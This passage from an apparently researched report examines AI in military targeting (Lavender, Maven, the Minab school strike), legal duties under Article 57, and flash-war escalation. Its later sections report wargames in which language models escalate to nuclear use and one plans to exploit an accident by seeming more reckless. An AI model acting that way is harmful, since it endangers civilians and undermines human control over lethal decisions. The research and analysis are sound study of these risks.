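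Automation can also give people more time. Crowe pointed out that the long range of the Aegis radar gives operators time to gather more data and make considered judgements, although the *Vincennes* lost much of this advantage by operating close to an airfield. People made the worst mistakes in that case. The computers had the right altitude and transponder code, so a rule that blocked firing at a climbing aircraft with a civilian code might have saved 290 lives. But an attacker who learned of such a rule could imitate an airliner, and American officers knew that Iranian military aircraft sometimes used civilian codes and routes.

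The argument is strongest for vehicle protection and for Phalanx, where people have too little time to judge and the target is very likely to be a weapon. Even then, the gun can fire at the wrong target. In February 1991 the battleship *Missouri* released clouds of metal strips to divert an Iraqi missile. A Phalanx in automatic mode on the frigate *Jarrett* fired at the strips, and several rounds hit the *Missouri*.

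The argument for exempting weapons that shoot only at missiles is weaker for Patriot and the long-range missiles of Aegis, which operate in airspace that aircraft also use. The exemption depends on the system correctly distinguishing missiles from aircraft. The Patriot crew fired at the Tornado because the computer had classified it as a missile, and the *Gettysburg*'s crew also mistook the F/A-18s for missiles.

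## Reviewing targets proposed by AI systems

The operator of a Phalanx gun has only seconds to decide because the missile is already on its way. An officer reviewing targets for an air campaign may be looking at a building that will still be there next month. If she runs short of time, it is usually because the software proposes more targets than the reviewers can study or because a commander wants the list finished by a certain hour. The two best-known figures on the subject, 20 seconds per target in Gaza and 48 seconds per strike in Iran, measure different things, and neither is the total time people spent on a target.

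### From data to a proposed target

A decision-support system gathers information, ranks options or proposes targets, and leaves the formal decision to a person. In targeting, these systems do much of the early work in the kill chain, the military sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result.

Suppose an army is looking for enemy fighters in a city. It collects phone records, intercepted calls, drone video and satellite images. Software groups the items that seem to concern the same person into one file. A model compares the file with those of known fighters and gives it a score. Everyone whose score is above a threshold goes on a list of proposed targets. Other programs may then track each person, suggest a weapon and estimate how many civilians a strike would kill.

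People can check a proposed target at several points. In the American system, intelligence staff vet the target by checking whether the evidence supports its description in the file. Planners and lawyers then validate it by checking that a strike would serve the commander's aims and be lawful. Finally, a commander approves the strike. Each of these people relies on the work of those before them. If the file wrongly describes a building as a naval headquarters, a careful lawyer can still approve the strike, because she assesses the target as the file describes it.

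The threshold for marking someone as a fighter affects both how much work reviewers have and how many names are wrong. Suppose the software screens a million adults, 10,000 of whom are fighters. With a low threshold, it marks 90 per cent of the fighters and 1 per cent of everyone else, which gives 9,000 correct names and 9,900 wrong ones. With a higher threshold, it marks 70 per cent of the fighters and 0.1 per cent of everyone else, which gives 7,000 correct names and 990 wrong ones. At ten minutes a name, reviewers need 3,150 hours for the first list and about 1,330 for the second. A commander who lowers the threshold to get more targets therefore gives reviewers less time for each name and a list with a larger share of wrong names.

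### Lavender and the 20-second check

The 20-second figure comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI systems during the war in Gaza. They described Lavender as a program that scored people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects in the first weeks of the war.

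One of the six, whom Abraham calls B., said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day. He checked only that the target was a man, because the armed groups were thought to have no women fighters, and he could often tell from a recording of the person's voice. In another remark, which Common Dreams quotes, he said the check took "just a few seconds". Officers did not have to find out why the program had chosen someone or read the intelligence behind the choice.

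The officers said the army adopted this procedure about two weeks into the war, after staff had checked several hundred names by hand and found about 90 per cent of them correct. If the same rate held for all 37,000 people, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700. Checking a target's sex would remove the women among them, but not a man the program had confused with someone of the same name or a man using a fighter's old phone.

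Judging by his numbers, B. doesn't seem to have been short of time for this task. If "dozens" means 60 targets, he spent 20 minutes a day on them, and an eight-hour shift would have allowed him eight minutes for each. He may have had other duties, but his review time seems to have depended on the procedure, because once his superiors required only a check of the target's sex, he had no reason to take longer. In that case, more reviewers would not have made the reviews more careful.

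The 20 seconds also leave out some of the human work before a strike. B. said that officers still had to estimate the harm to civilians, and someone had to find the target. According to The Conversation, another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when a marked person returned home, often to his family. These later steps concerned when to strike and how many other people might die, so they gave officers little occasion to ask whether the man was a fighter.

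The Israeli military denies much of this. In response to the investigation, it said it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. A columnist in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) wrote that the military calls the software's output advisory, while officers call the human review a rubber stamp.

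Both accounts of the review could be accurate, because the military was describing what analysts should do and B. was describing what he did. The claim that Lavender is only a database is harder to reconcile with the officers' description of scores, or with a recorded 2023 lecture in which an officer from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described using machine learning to find people who resembled known Hamas members. Logs of when officers opened and approved each file could show how long each review took, but the military hasn't published any.

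The officers agreed that checks were light, which makes the general claim fairly credible. The number is less well supported because it rests on one man's memory of one period of the war. Large news organisations helped make it famous, but their coverage adds little evidence because they were mostly reporting the same interviews. According to Fortune (2024), +972 had also shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian.

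Lavender marked people, while Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), a separate Israeli system, proposes buildings and other structures to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that Gospel had produced 100 targets a day during fighting in 2021, compared with about 50 a year in Gaza before, a roughly 730-fold increase in the daily rate. B.'s figure does not show how long officers spent reviewing Gospel's proposals. That review would also differ because officers need to know what people now use a building for, rather than who a person is.

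### Maven and the claim that 20 people did the work of 2,000

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 to bring AI into targeting and logistics. Its main product is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built. Katrina Manson, who wrote a history of the project, says in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) that every US combatant command (the Pentagon's term for its largest headquarters) now uses it. According to Air Force Times, the system combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals on one screen, then classifies targets, recommends weapons and generates strike plans.

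Supporters of Maven often say that it lets 20 people do the work of 2,000. The comparison comes from *Building the Tech Coalition*, a 2024 case study by Emelia Probasco at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). She studied the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed Maven with technology companies through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. She compared the corps's targeting cell of about 20 people with the American targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had about 2,000 people and a reputation as the most efficient in recent US history.

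The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, a group that campaigns for missile defence, repeats the claim and adds that the corps matched the older cell's efficiency during exercises. Exercises are a poor test of whether staff can find mistakes in old intelligence, because the organisers usually know what is at each location. The comparison also cannot show how much of the saving came from AI, because armies had gained better networks, digital maps and many more drones since 2003.

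Even if the claim is right, each target may have received less human attention than before. Suppose a cell has to handle 1,000 targets in one eight-hour shift. With 2,000 people, it can spend 16 hours of staff time on each target, but with 20 people it can spend only 9.6 minutes. Much of the lost time was probably clerical work, such as copying coordinates between systems, and losing that does no harm, but some of it was the time of people who might have noticed that a photograph was old.

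The corps also aimed to make 1,000 good decisions in an hour, counting decisions to reject a target as well as to accept one. That is one decision every 3.6 seconds for the whole cell. If 20 people divide the decisions equally, each has 72 seconds per target, less than the officer with 300 targets has.

### What 48 seconds per strike measures

Press reports put the opening attack on Iran, on 28 February 2026, at about 900 strikes in 12 hours. The division is simple:

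12 × 3,600 ÷ 900 = 48 seconds

The 48 seconds is the average interval between strikes, not the time anyone had to review one. If 20 teams had reviewed targets in parallel during the attack, each team would have had 16 minutes per target (20 × 48 seconds). If they had also worked eight hours a day for the five days before, they would have had another 53 minutes per target. Staff may have vetted some targets months or years earlier.

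The number of decisions also depends on whether the reports counted strikes or targets. Two missiles fired at one building might be two strikes on one target, which would require only one decision. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* cites a later figure from Bloomberg's reporting of more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds.

The 48-second interval would be a fair measure of review time only if a single commander personally confirmed each target just before the strike. To work out how long reviewers had, researchers would need to know the number of teams, the dates they started and the time they spent on other work. The Pentagon has published none of these figures.

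Officials have said more about the time saved. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, as saying on 11 March that AI tools could reduce work that had taken hours or even days to seconds. He added that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, and Egypt Independent repeats those figures.

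President Trump at first blamed Iran, but by 11 March a preliminary American military inquiry had found the United States responsible, two US officials told The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). The Pentagon had not published the full inquiry by mid-October. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to withhold it until after the elections of 3 November.

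Most of what follows therefore comes from unnamed officials who described the inquiry to journalists. Torpey, Hindustan Times and many other outlets retell the same Bloomberg investigation, so they don't independently confirm it. CNN and the Los Angeles Times had their own sources.

The evidence that the data was old is the strongest, because anyone can look at the satellite images. The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, one of Iran's armed forces. It gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, according to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Walls seem to have cut the school off from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. American databases still listed the site as military in 2026.

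One American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them. Torpey writes that the notes went into a system not connected to the main targeting database, so the people who planned the strike never saw them. More time with the targeting database alone would not have helped them, because it did not contain the correction.

But a reviewer could have found the error without that database, because the school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. Searching the coordinates might have taken a minute or two, which is the best reason to think that haste contributed. Bloomberg's sources said that the administration's demand for an overwhelming opening attack had reduced the time for additional confirmation. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites three CNN sources who went further. They said that staff, for the sake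 of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, although the Pentagon's target-development software contained alerts about it.

If CNN's sources are right, planners ignored the warnings much as Knight Capital's staff ignored 97 emails before the market opened. This account is less certain than the satellite evidence because it depends on three anonymous people and the Pentagon has not confirmed it. Still, the school was a building that could not move, so no flight time or fleeting opportunity required planners to finish checking it by 28 February. The deadline came from the date of the attack and the decision to hit so many targets at once.

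Staff cuts made the deadline harder to meet. The Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm had lost roughly 90 per cent of their members, leaving fewer than 20 people across the department, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the school before the strike. If each of 1,000 targets had needed only five minutes of a specialist's time, Central Command's remaining specialist would have needed more than ten eight-hour shifts to review them all, while the former team of ten could have finished in about one.

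The evidence on AI is weaker and harder to interpret. Officials told Bloomberg that staff had entered the Minab site into Maven along with other candidates, and that the system had returned it as a recommended target for the first day. The Decoder reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, which is built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day. But the site had been wrongly labeled as military before Maven recommended it. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, points out that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack a school.

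AI more plausibly played an indirect role. According to the officials, some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or contradictory records, though it isn't clear why. If so, they took the lack of an alarm as a sign that the data was good, an example of automation bias. Palantir answers that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing shows its software was at fault. This is a fair point about the source of the error, but it is less persuasive as a defence of how staff used the tool, because a system that ranks 1,000 targets in minutes encourages people to believe that someone or something has checked them.

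American forces had made a similar mistake without modern AI. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Intelligence officers had been looking for a Yugoslav arms agency, but they used a poor method to locate it and marked the embassy's location instead. The databases meant to catch such errors did not show that the embassy had moved there. One intelligence officer raised doubts about the target before the attack, but they didn't reach the right people in time.

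The case suggests that old data alone can cause such a strike. In Minab, haste and misplaced trust in software probably reduced the chance that anyone would find the mistake. The school might have been on the list even without Maven, but planners working through a shorter list by hand would have had more chances to look at a recent picture.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Palantir has also added a tool that looks for reasons to disqualify a target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. The tool could save a reviewer hours of searching, but if it reads only the main targeting database, it would miss a note like the analyst's 2019 one.

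### Whether faster analysis gives people more time to judge

The strike was part of the background to a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. According to Young Journalists Club, an Iranian state news outlet, a researcher on AI governance told the hearing that an approval button does not prove effective control, and that approval can become a formality when systems produce results faster than an operator can assess them. She said the risk was greater for an operator working with several systems at once.

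The Iranian government has an interest in publicising criticism of American targeting, so its media's account should be read with caution. The account does, however, match Oliverio's on the main point.

American officials say that the software only helps people decide. In 2023, Central Command hired Andrew Moore, a former head of AI at Google's cloud business, as its first AI adviser. He and the command's chief technology officer told Fox News at the time that the military meant to keep humans in charge of decisions. Moore discussed the issue again in an October 2026 interview with Federal News Network, a broadcaster that covers the US government. According to Young Journalists Club, he said that speed should create more opportunity for human judgement instead of replacing it, and that people should be able to follow the chain of evidence and consult independent sources before deciding. Federal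 News Network's *AI Goes to War* (2026), published that month, asks whether AI should ever make a high-stakes call before humans can verify it.

Faster analysis could give commanders more time to decide whether to strike a target. In MeriTalk's *Former NSA Director* (2026), Keith Alexander, a former director of the National Security Agency, recalled that intercepted intelligence in Iraq once took 16 hours to reach the people who needed it to find a target. Engineers and operational staff redesigned the process and cut the delay to about a minute. If a target stays in one house for 17 hours, the old delay leaves a commander one hour to decide before the target moves, and the new one leaves almost 17. The commander could use the extra time to watch the house and see whether children live there.

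Software can also give reviewers evidence they could not otherwise see. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads the Air Force's special operations command, told a congressional committee that his troops had used AI during the Iran war to produce lower-classification versions of top secret intelligence within seconds. This made the intelligence easier to share with drone operators, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026). The same use of AI would help an officer who struggles to check a score mainly because its source is too secret for her to read.

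These benefits depend on commanders using the saved time for judgement, and officials give different accounts of how they want to use it. Melissa Johnson, who oversees purchasing for US Special Operations Command, told the Associated Press that AI should enhance an operator's judgement without replacing it. But an anonymous Pentagon official told the same reporters that the aim was to identify targets faster and so speed up strikes. Helen Toner, the interim head of CSET, said both descriptions were true. In the opening attack on Iran, the military seems to have used much of the saved time to strike more targets sooner.

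Commanders who want a careful review can still get a misleading one if they ask an AI system for evidence to support a suspicion instead of testing it. Young Journalists Club reports that Moore, in a later interview, gave the example of someone who suspects a house in a civilian area because a black pickup truck is parked nearby. The person asks the system for supporting evidence and within seconds gets 15,000 items that seem to fit, but the house may still be the wrong one.

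Reading those items at one per second would take more than four hours. Their number is also weaker evidence than it seems. Like readings from sensors that share a fault, thousands of items that all come from one mistaken report are no better evidence than the report itself. A reviewer might learn more in five minutes by asking for the strongest evidence against the suspicion, or for the number of independent sources, than in four hours of reading the list.

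*How An AI-Generated Intelligence Report Almost Triggered US-China War* (NDTV, 2026) relays CNN's account of another case from the Iran war, in which a human check worked. An analyst with a US special operations command used a chatbot while studying a Chinese ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot wrongly identified the ship's cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst's report circulated, and the military prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked at the underlying information, found the error and called off the operation.

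The officials succeeded because they examined the information behind the report, and because a ship moves slowly enough to give them time. Even so, they nearly failed. Several people had presumably read the report before anyone examined that information, and each may have assumed that someone else had checked it. The episode supports the officials who say that people can catch a machine's mistakes, but it also shows that an operation can go a long way before anyone does.

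### What Article 57 requires

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the main written rules on precautions in attack. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must also take all feasible precautions to avoid or minimise harm to civilians when they choose weapons and methods. They must refrain from an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. If it becomes apparent that the target is civilian, the people in charge must cancel or suspend the attack.

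The United States and Iran have signed the protocol but not ratified it, and Israel has not signed it. Many of its rules on precautions still bind all three countries as customary law, which arises from what states consistently do and accept as an obligation.

Several states declared when they ratified the protocol that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. Because feasibility depends on circumstances, Article 57 sets no minimum number of seconds. A soldier under fire from a window may have two seconds to decide whether to shoot back, while planners choosing buildings for an attack next month have weeks. A 60-second minimum would be impossible for the soldier to meet and far too short for the planners.

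A minimum review time would also be the wrong test. B. could have listened to each recording for a minute instead of 20 seconds and learned nothing more about whether the man was a fighter. The legal test is whether people took the steps available to them, such as looking at a recent image or consulting a second source. A very short review time is still useful evidence, because nobody can read a file in 20 seconds, but investigators would also need to know what others had already checked.

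The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran applied this standard to Minab in September 2026. As Torpey reports, the mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that the failure "went beyond mere negligence". The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. "Reasonable grounds" requires less proof than a criminal conviction, and the finding does not bind any court. But there had been years to notice the playground markings, so the case that more checking was feasible is strong.

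Deciding who should have checked the targets is harder. Officers on the eve of the attack may have had no time to examine every site, and some may reasonably have trusted an official database. After the Belgrade bombing, a committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal recommended against an investigation because another agency had given the aircrew and their leaders the wrong information. But the committee also wrote that commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets. A state that cuts its review staff and then orders 1,000 strikes in a day can hardly use the resulting lack of time as an excuse.

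Article 57 may also require more of armies as their software improves, because what is feasible depends on the tools they have. In 1999, a large staff would have needed many days to compare 1,000 coordinates with recent images and public maps. If a program can now do most of that work in minutes and pass the doubtful cases to a person, planners who have one will struggle to argue that the comparison was not feasible.

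## Escalation between automated systems

A flash war is a conflict that automated systems on opposing sides escalate before people can intervene. Each side's systems would react to what the other's had just done, and the exchange could go through many rounds before anyone understood how it began. The name comes from the 2010 stock market flash crash. No flash war has happened, so researchers have studied the idea mainly through wargames and computer simulations.

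### What a flash war requires

Suppose two rival navies are patrolling the same strait when one loses control of a drone, which drifts towards the other's ship. Software on the ship classifies the drone as a threat and jams its radio link. The drone owners' software treats jamming as the start of an attack, so it jams the ship's radar. The ship's crew have authorised their system to fire at anything that blinds the radar, so it launches a missile. Every step after the first mistake follows a rule that somebody approved, but by the time officers on both sides try to contact each other, it is too late to stop the missile.

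An exchange like this can outrun people only if four things are true at once:

- Both sides have automated their responses. If one side waits for a person to decide, the exchange moves at that person's pace.
- Each side's systems react to the other's. A gun that shoots down a missile gives the enemy's guns nothing new to shoot at, but a battery that fires back at the launcher does.
- The responses grow. If each side answers with less force than it met, the exchange fades.
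- No physical delay intervenes. A jamming signal arrives almost instantly, but a shell can take up to a minute to land and a ship may need hours to get into position.

The second condition helps explain why decades of automatic air defence have not led to a flash war. Phalanx and Patriot fire at approaching objects, so their mistakes have killed people without setting off the enemy's defences. The last condition depends partly on policy. Flight time slows the exchange if the defender waits for the missile to land, but a government that responds to the launch gives up most of that delay.

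Automated responses might escalate because designers build military systems to win. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* compares the problem to the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. Suppose each side scores 3 if neither fires and 1 if both do. If only one fires, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each side scores higher by firing, whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), but if both fire, each scores 1 instead of the 3 it would have scored if neither had fired.

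But the designers choose the scores. If they subtract 2 points from any side that fires, to represent the risk of a wider war, holding fire becomes the better choice in both cases (3 instead of 2, or 0 instead of −1). A battlefield system can count hits and losses quite easily, but nobody knows how many points to subtract for the risk of a wider war.

### A toy model

A toy model, meant only as an illustration, shows how growth and speed combine. Suppose the exchange starts at a level of 1 and each response is *k* times as forceful as the last. After *n* rounds the level is *k*ⁿ. If people need *T* seconds to intervene and each round lasts *t* seconds, then:

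level when people intervene = *k*^(*T*/*t*)

With people intervening after 60 seconds, the results are:

| Each response compared with the last (*k*) | One-second rounds | Ten-second rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.002 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 304 | 1.8 |
| 1.2 | 56,348 | 3.0 |

If each response is 10 per cent stronger than the last, after a minute the conflict reaches about 300 times its starting level with one-second rounds, but only 1.8 times with ten-second rounds. To hold the faster exchange to 1.8 times, people would have to stop it after six seconds. In this model, if each response is weaker than the last (*k* below 1), the exchange dies out, and shorter rounds make it die out sooner.

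One cautious side can prevent escalation even when the other responds with more force than it met, but only if it is cautious enough. If one side answers with 1.3 times the force it met and the other with 0.7 times, each pair of responses multiplies the level of force by 0.91, and the conflict fades. If the cautious side answers with 0.9 times the force instead, each pair multiplies the level by 1.17, and the conflict grows.

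Breaking Defense (2024) reported that experts in a tabletop game run by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution thought the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules for drones and uncrewed ships, even if China rejected or broke them. The experts thought this was still the best way to reduce the risk of accidents and unwanted escalation by algorithms.

Nobody has measured *k* for any pair of real weapons, and force has no single unit. The model also lets the level of force rise forever, while real militaries run out of missiles, and it assumes that every response is the same multiple of the last. Suppose instead that a system responds in kind 99 times in 100 but launches a major attack the other time. The chance of at least one major attack is 6 per cent in 6 rounds (1 − 0.99⁶) and 45 per cent in 60 rounds. A faster exchange gives a rare, extreme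 response more chances to occur before anyone steps in.

### RAND's wargame with automated forces

RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the government, published the best-known game about conflict between automated systems in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In the scenario, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against a China that dominated East Asia, and all four had AI and autonomous weapons. Yuna Wong, the first author, said in a RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), that the team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed could lead to escalation at machine speed.

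According to RAND's summary, the speed of autonomous systems "did lead to inadvertent escalation" in the game. Wong said the machines escalated in ways that people had not expected and could not manage.

An article for Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation (2020) describes the moves in the game. American forces began with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI adviser, but this had little effect. Japan and the United States then held exercises around the disputed Senkaku Islands with their missile defences fully automatic, and China only watched. China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port on its AI's instructions. The American players could see no point in this, and the blockade failed.

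China then began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths in the game. China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which withdrew with some casualties, and declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking China's carriers next.

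This sequence seems slower and more deliberate than a flash war. Moving a destroyer to a port takes hours or days, and the allies sank the submarine because they had concluded China's behaviour was unacceptable. The Sasakawa article emphasizes misunderstanding more than speed. The American players could not tell what the one-ship blockade was for, and the Chinese players may have thought it safe to attack uncrewed ships and aircraft. Speed may have mattered within individual moves that the article leaves out.

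The game offers better evidence of what causes escalation. RAND's team had speculated that robots might destroy one another without anyone caring, but Wong said the first human deaths "really raised the temperature". Uncrewed weapons can therefore make the early rounds of a conflict seem minor until people are killed. RAND considered a force most dangerous when machines made most of the decisions and people were on the battlefield, as on the Chinese side in this game. The allies had the reverse arrangement, which was less likely to escalate but let China decide when the conflict would intensify.

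The players also changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to show resolve. A commander who switches a ship to automatic fire signals to the enemy that she no longer fully controls whether it fires. This may deter an attack, but it also removes from the decision the person who could have recognised a false alarm.

RAND did not run a comparison game with slower systems, so it is unclear how much of the escalation came from speed. The game also involved no real autonomous weapons, so the players had to imagine how such weapons would behave.

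### Language models in simulated crises

More recent studies replace the human players with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models from 2023 in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each game, one model played all eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. The countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences.

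Most of the models escalated even when the game began without a conflict, and all five sometimes escalated suddenly. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. These models are several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, think such findings have caused too much alarm. They repeated part of the experiment with a small, freely available model. Reducing the randomness of its answers almost to zero cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear attacks.

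These simple changes had large effects, but the results come from one model and ten games per setting. Even with the de-escalation instruction, the conflict intensified over the 14 days, reaching a score of 6.5 on the last day, compared with 11.1 without the instruction. All eight countries received the instruction, but in a real conflict a government can instruct only its own software. That may be enough, as in the toy model, if its software's responses are mild enough to offset the enemy's.

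Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They moved simultaneously, so neither could wait to see what the other did.

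All the games involved nuclear threats or displays. Claude escalated to tactical nuclear use or beyond in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. After one side made a nuclear move, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. The models had eight ways to make concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and used none of them.

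Payne also built in accidents, which resemble the first step of a flash war. The program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more forceful one and notified only that model, so its opponent saw an escalation with no indication that it was unintended. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games. The side responsible sometimes tried to exploit the accident. In one game, Gemini planned to take advantage of seeming more reckless than it was. Two of GPT-5.2's games ended in all-out war after an accident escalated an already extreme choice.

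GPT-5.2 escalated much further when games had a deadline. On a scale where 1,000 means all-out nuclear war, its median peak was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. It reached tactical nuclear use in every game with a deadline and in 17 per cent of those without. Testing it only without a deadline would have greatly understated its willingness to escalate.

Payne counted his deadlines in turns, however, so the models had as much time to think on the last turn as on the first. GPT-5.2 was running out of moves, which is a different pressure from having 20 seconds to answer. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, as Payne acknowledges, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. And a game that ends on turn 15 gives the losing player little reason to worry about what happens afterward, whereas a real leader who uses nuclear weapons and survives has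 to live with the consequences.

The roles may also have made the models more aggressive. Payne told them that one of the two leaders was unpredictable and tolerated risk, so some of the recklessness may come from playing that character accurately.

In a larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model gives the same advice twice. They wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation, and collected some 380,000 answers from eight models. In the escalation scenarios, 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model, recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons. Nearly all of these recommended threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers.

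The researchers put each question to each model five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed on escalation only 43 per cent of the time, and the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers to 24 per cent of the questions. An officer who tests such a model once may see a moderate recommendation and miss the threat it would produce on another run. An answer that is rare in testing becomes likely to appear over many rapid rounds.

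Jensen and colleagues used single multiple-choice questions, which is not how an adviser would normally use a language model. The models could not ask for more information, although a careful person facing an ambiguous warning would probably do that first. The researchers also had no answers from human experts to compare, so their figures don't show whether the models were more aggressive than people.

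Other studies comparing people and models have had mixed results. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared 107 national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Payne describes the models in that study as significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen and colleagues say only that they can be. But in a Taiwan Strait game described in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), the human team kept escalating and the AI played defensively. Whether a model escalates seems to depend heavily on the model and the situation.

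Most of this research measures readiness to escalate, which is relevant to *k* in the toy model, and hardly any of it measures speed. In Rivera's simulation, each turn represented one day. To test speed, researchers would need to run the same systems through the same crisis with rounds of different lengths, and give a human supervisor the chance to stop it.

### How far markets resemble wars

The market analogy shows that reasonable rules can combine to do damage nobody intended. An investor who sells when prices fall protects herself, but if everyone does it, prices fall further. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that military systems could interact in the same way, and that a war between adversaries would be even less predictable than a regulated market.

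The article goes too far in calling high-frequency traders the primary drivers of the 2010 crash, since their holdings were too small to have caused it. The crash is a better example of a single badly designed rule, which made the fund company's program sell faster as trading volume rose.

Market prices can also recover without an agreement between traders, because someone usually wants to buy a share once it becomes cheap enough. In war, damage can make leaders more cautious or make them want revenge, so nobody can count on it to bring the conflict back to where it started.

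Traders send their orders to an exchange, which can stop all trading at once and later cancel the worst trades, but no comparable authority controls two armies at war. Both sides would have to install a military circuit breaker and trust each other to leave it on, and nothing could reverse the deaths that occurred before it took effect.

Armed forces also have far less chance than trading firms to learn from experience. Trading programs meet one another every working day, so firms can discover many harmful interactions while the losses are still small. Rival armies hide how their systems respond, and those systems may meet for the first time in a real crisis. In this respect the comparison with markets understates the danger. But trading firms make money by running their programs at full speed all day, while a navy can leave its weapons on hold for years, so there are far fewer opportunities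 for a military accident.

### The argument that AI could steady a crisis

Some analysts think AI could make crises less dangerous. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, whose authors include Benjamin Jensen, argues that warnings about flash wars were based on scenarios and illustrative games that had not tested those warnings. Rivals often fight because each misjudges the other's strength or intentions, so software that helps leaders see what the other side is doing should make deterrence work better.

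CSIS adds that an AI trained on past events would have learned that wars are rare, so it should be slow to interpret extra surveillance flights as the start of one. That is plausible for software that estimates the chance of war, but the systems in the strait only followed rules for responding to jamming. Designers who fear a surprise attack more than a false alarm can also set a very low threshold for a warning.

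To test its argument, CSIS ran two tabletop exercises in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. The players led an invented country whose ally was in a territorial dispute with a nuclear-armed rival. CSIS randomly divided them into two groups, one that knew how much the rival relied on AI and one that knew only that the rival had AI. Both groups played the same three rounds, and the rival followed a script. The rounds began with a crisis short of war, moved to limited strikes on the ally, and ended with much wider conventional strikes on the ally and the players' own country.

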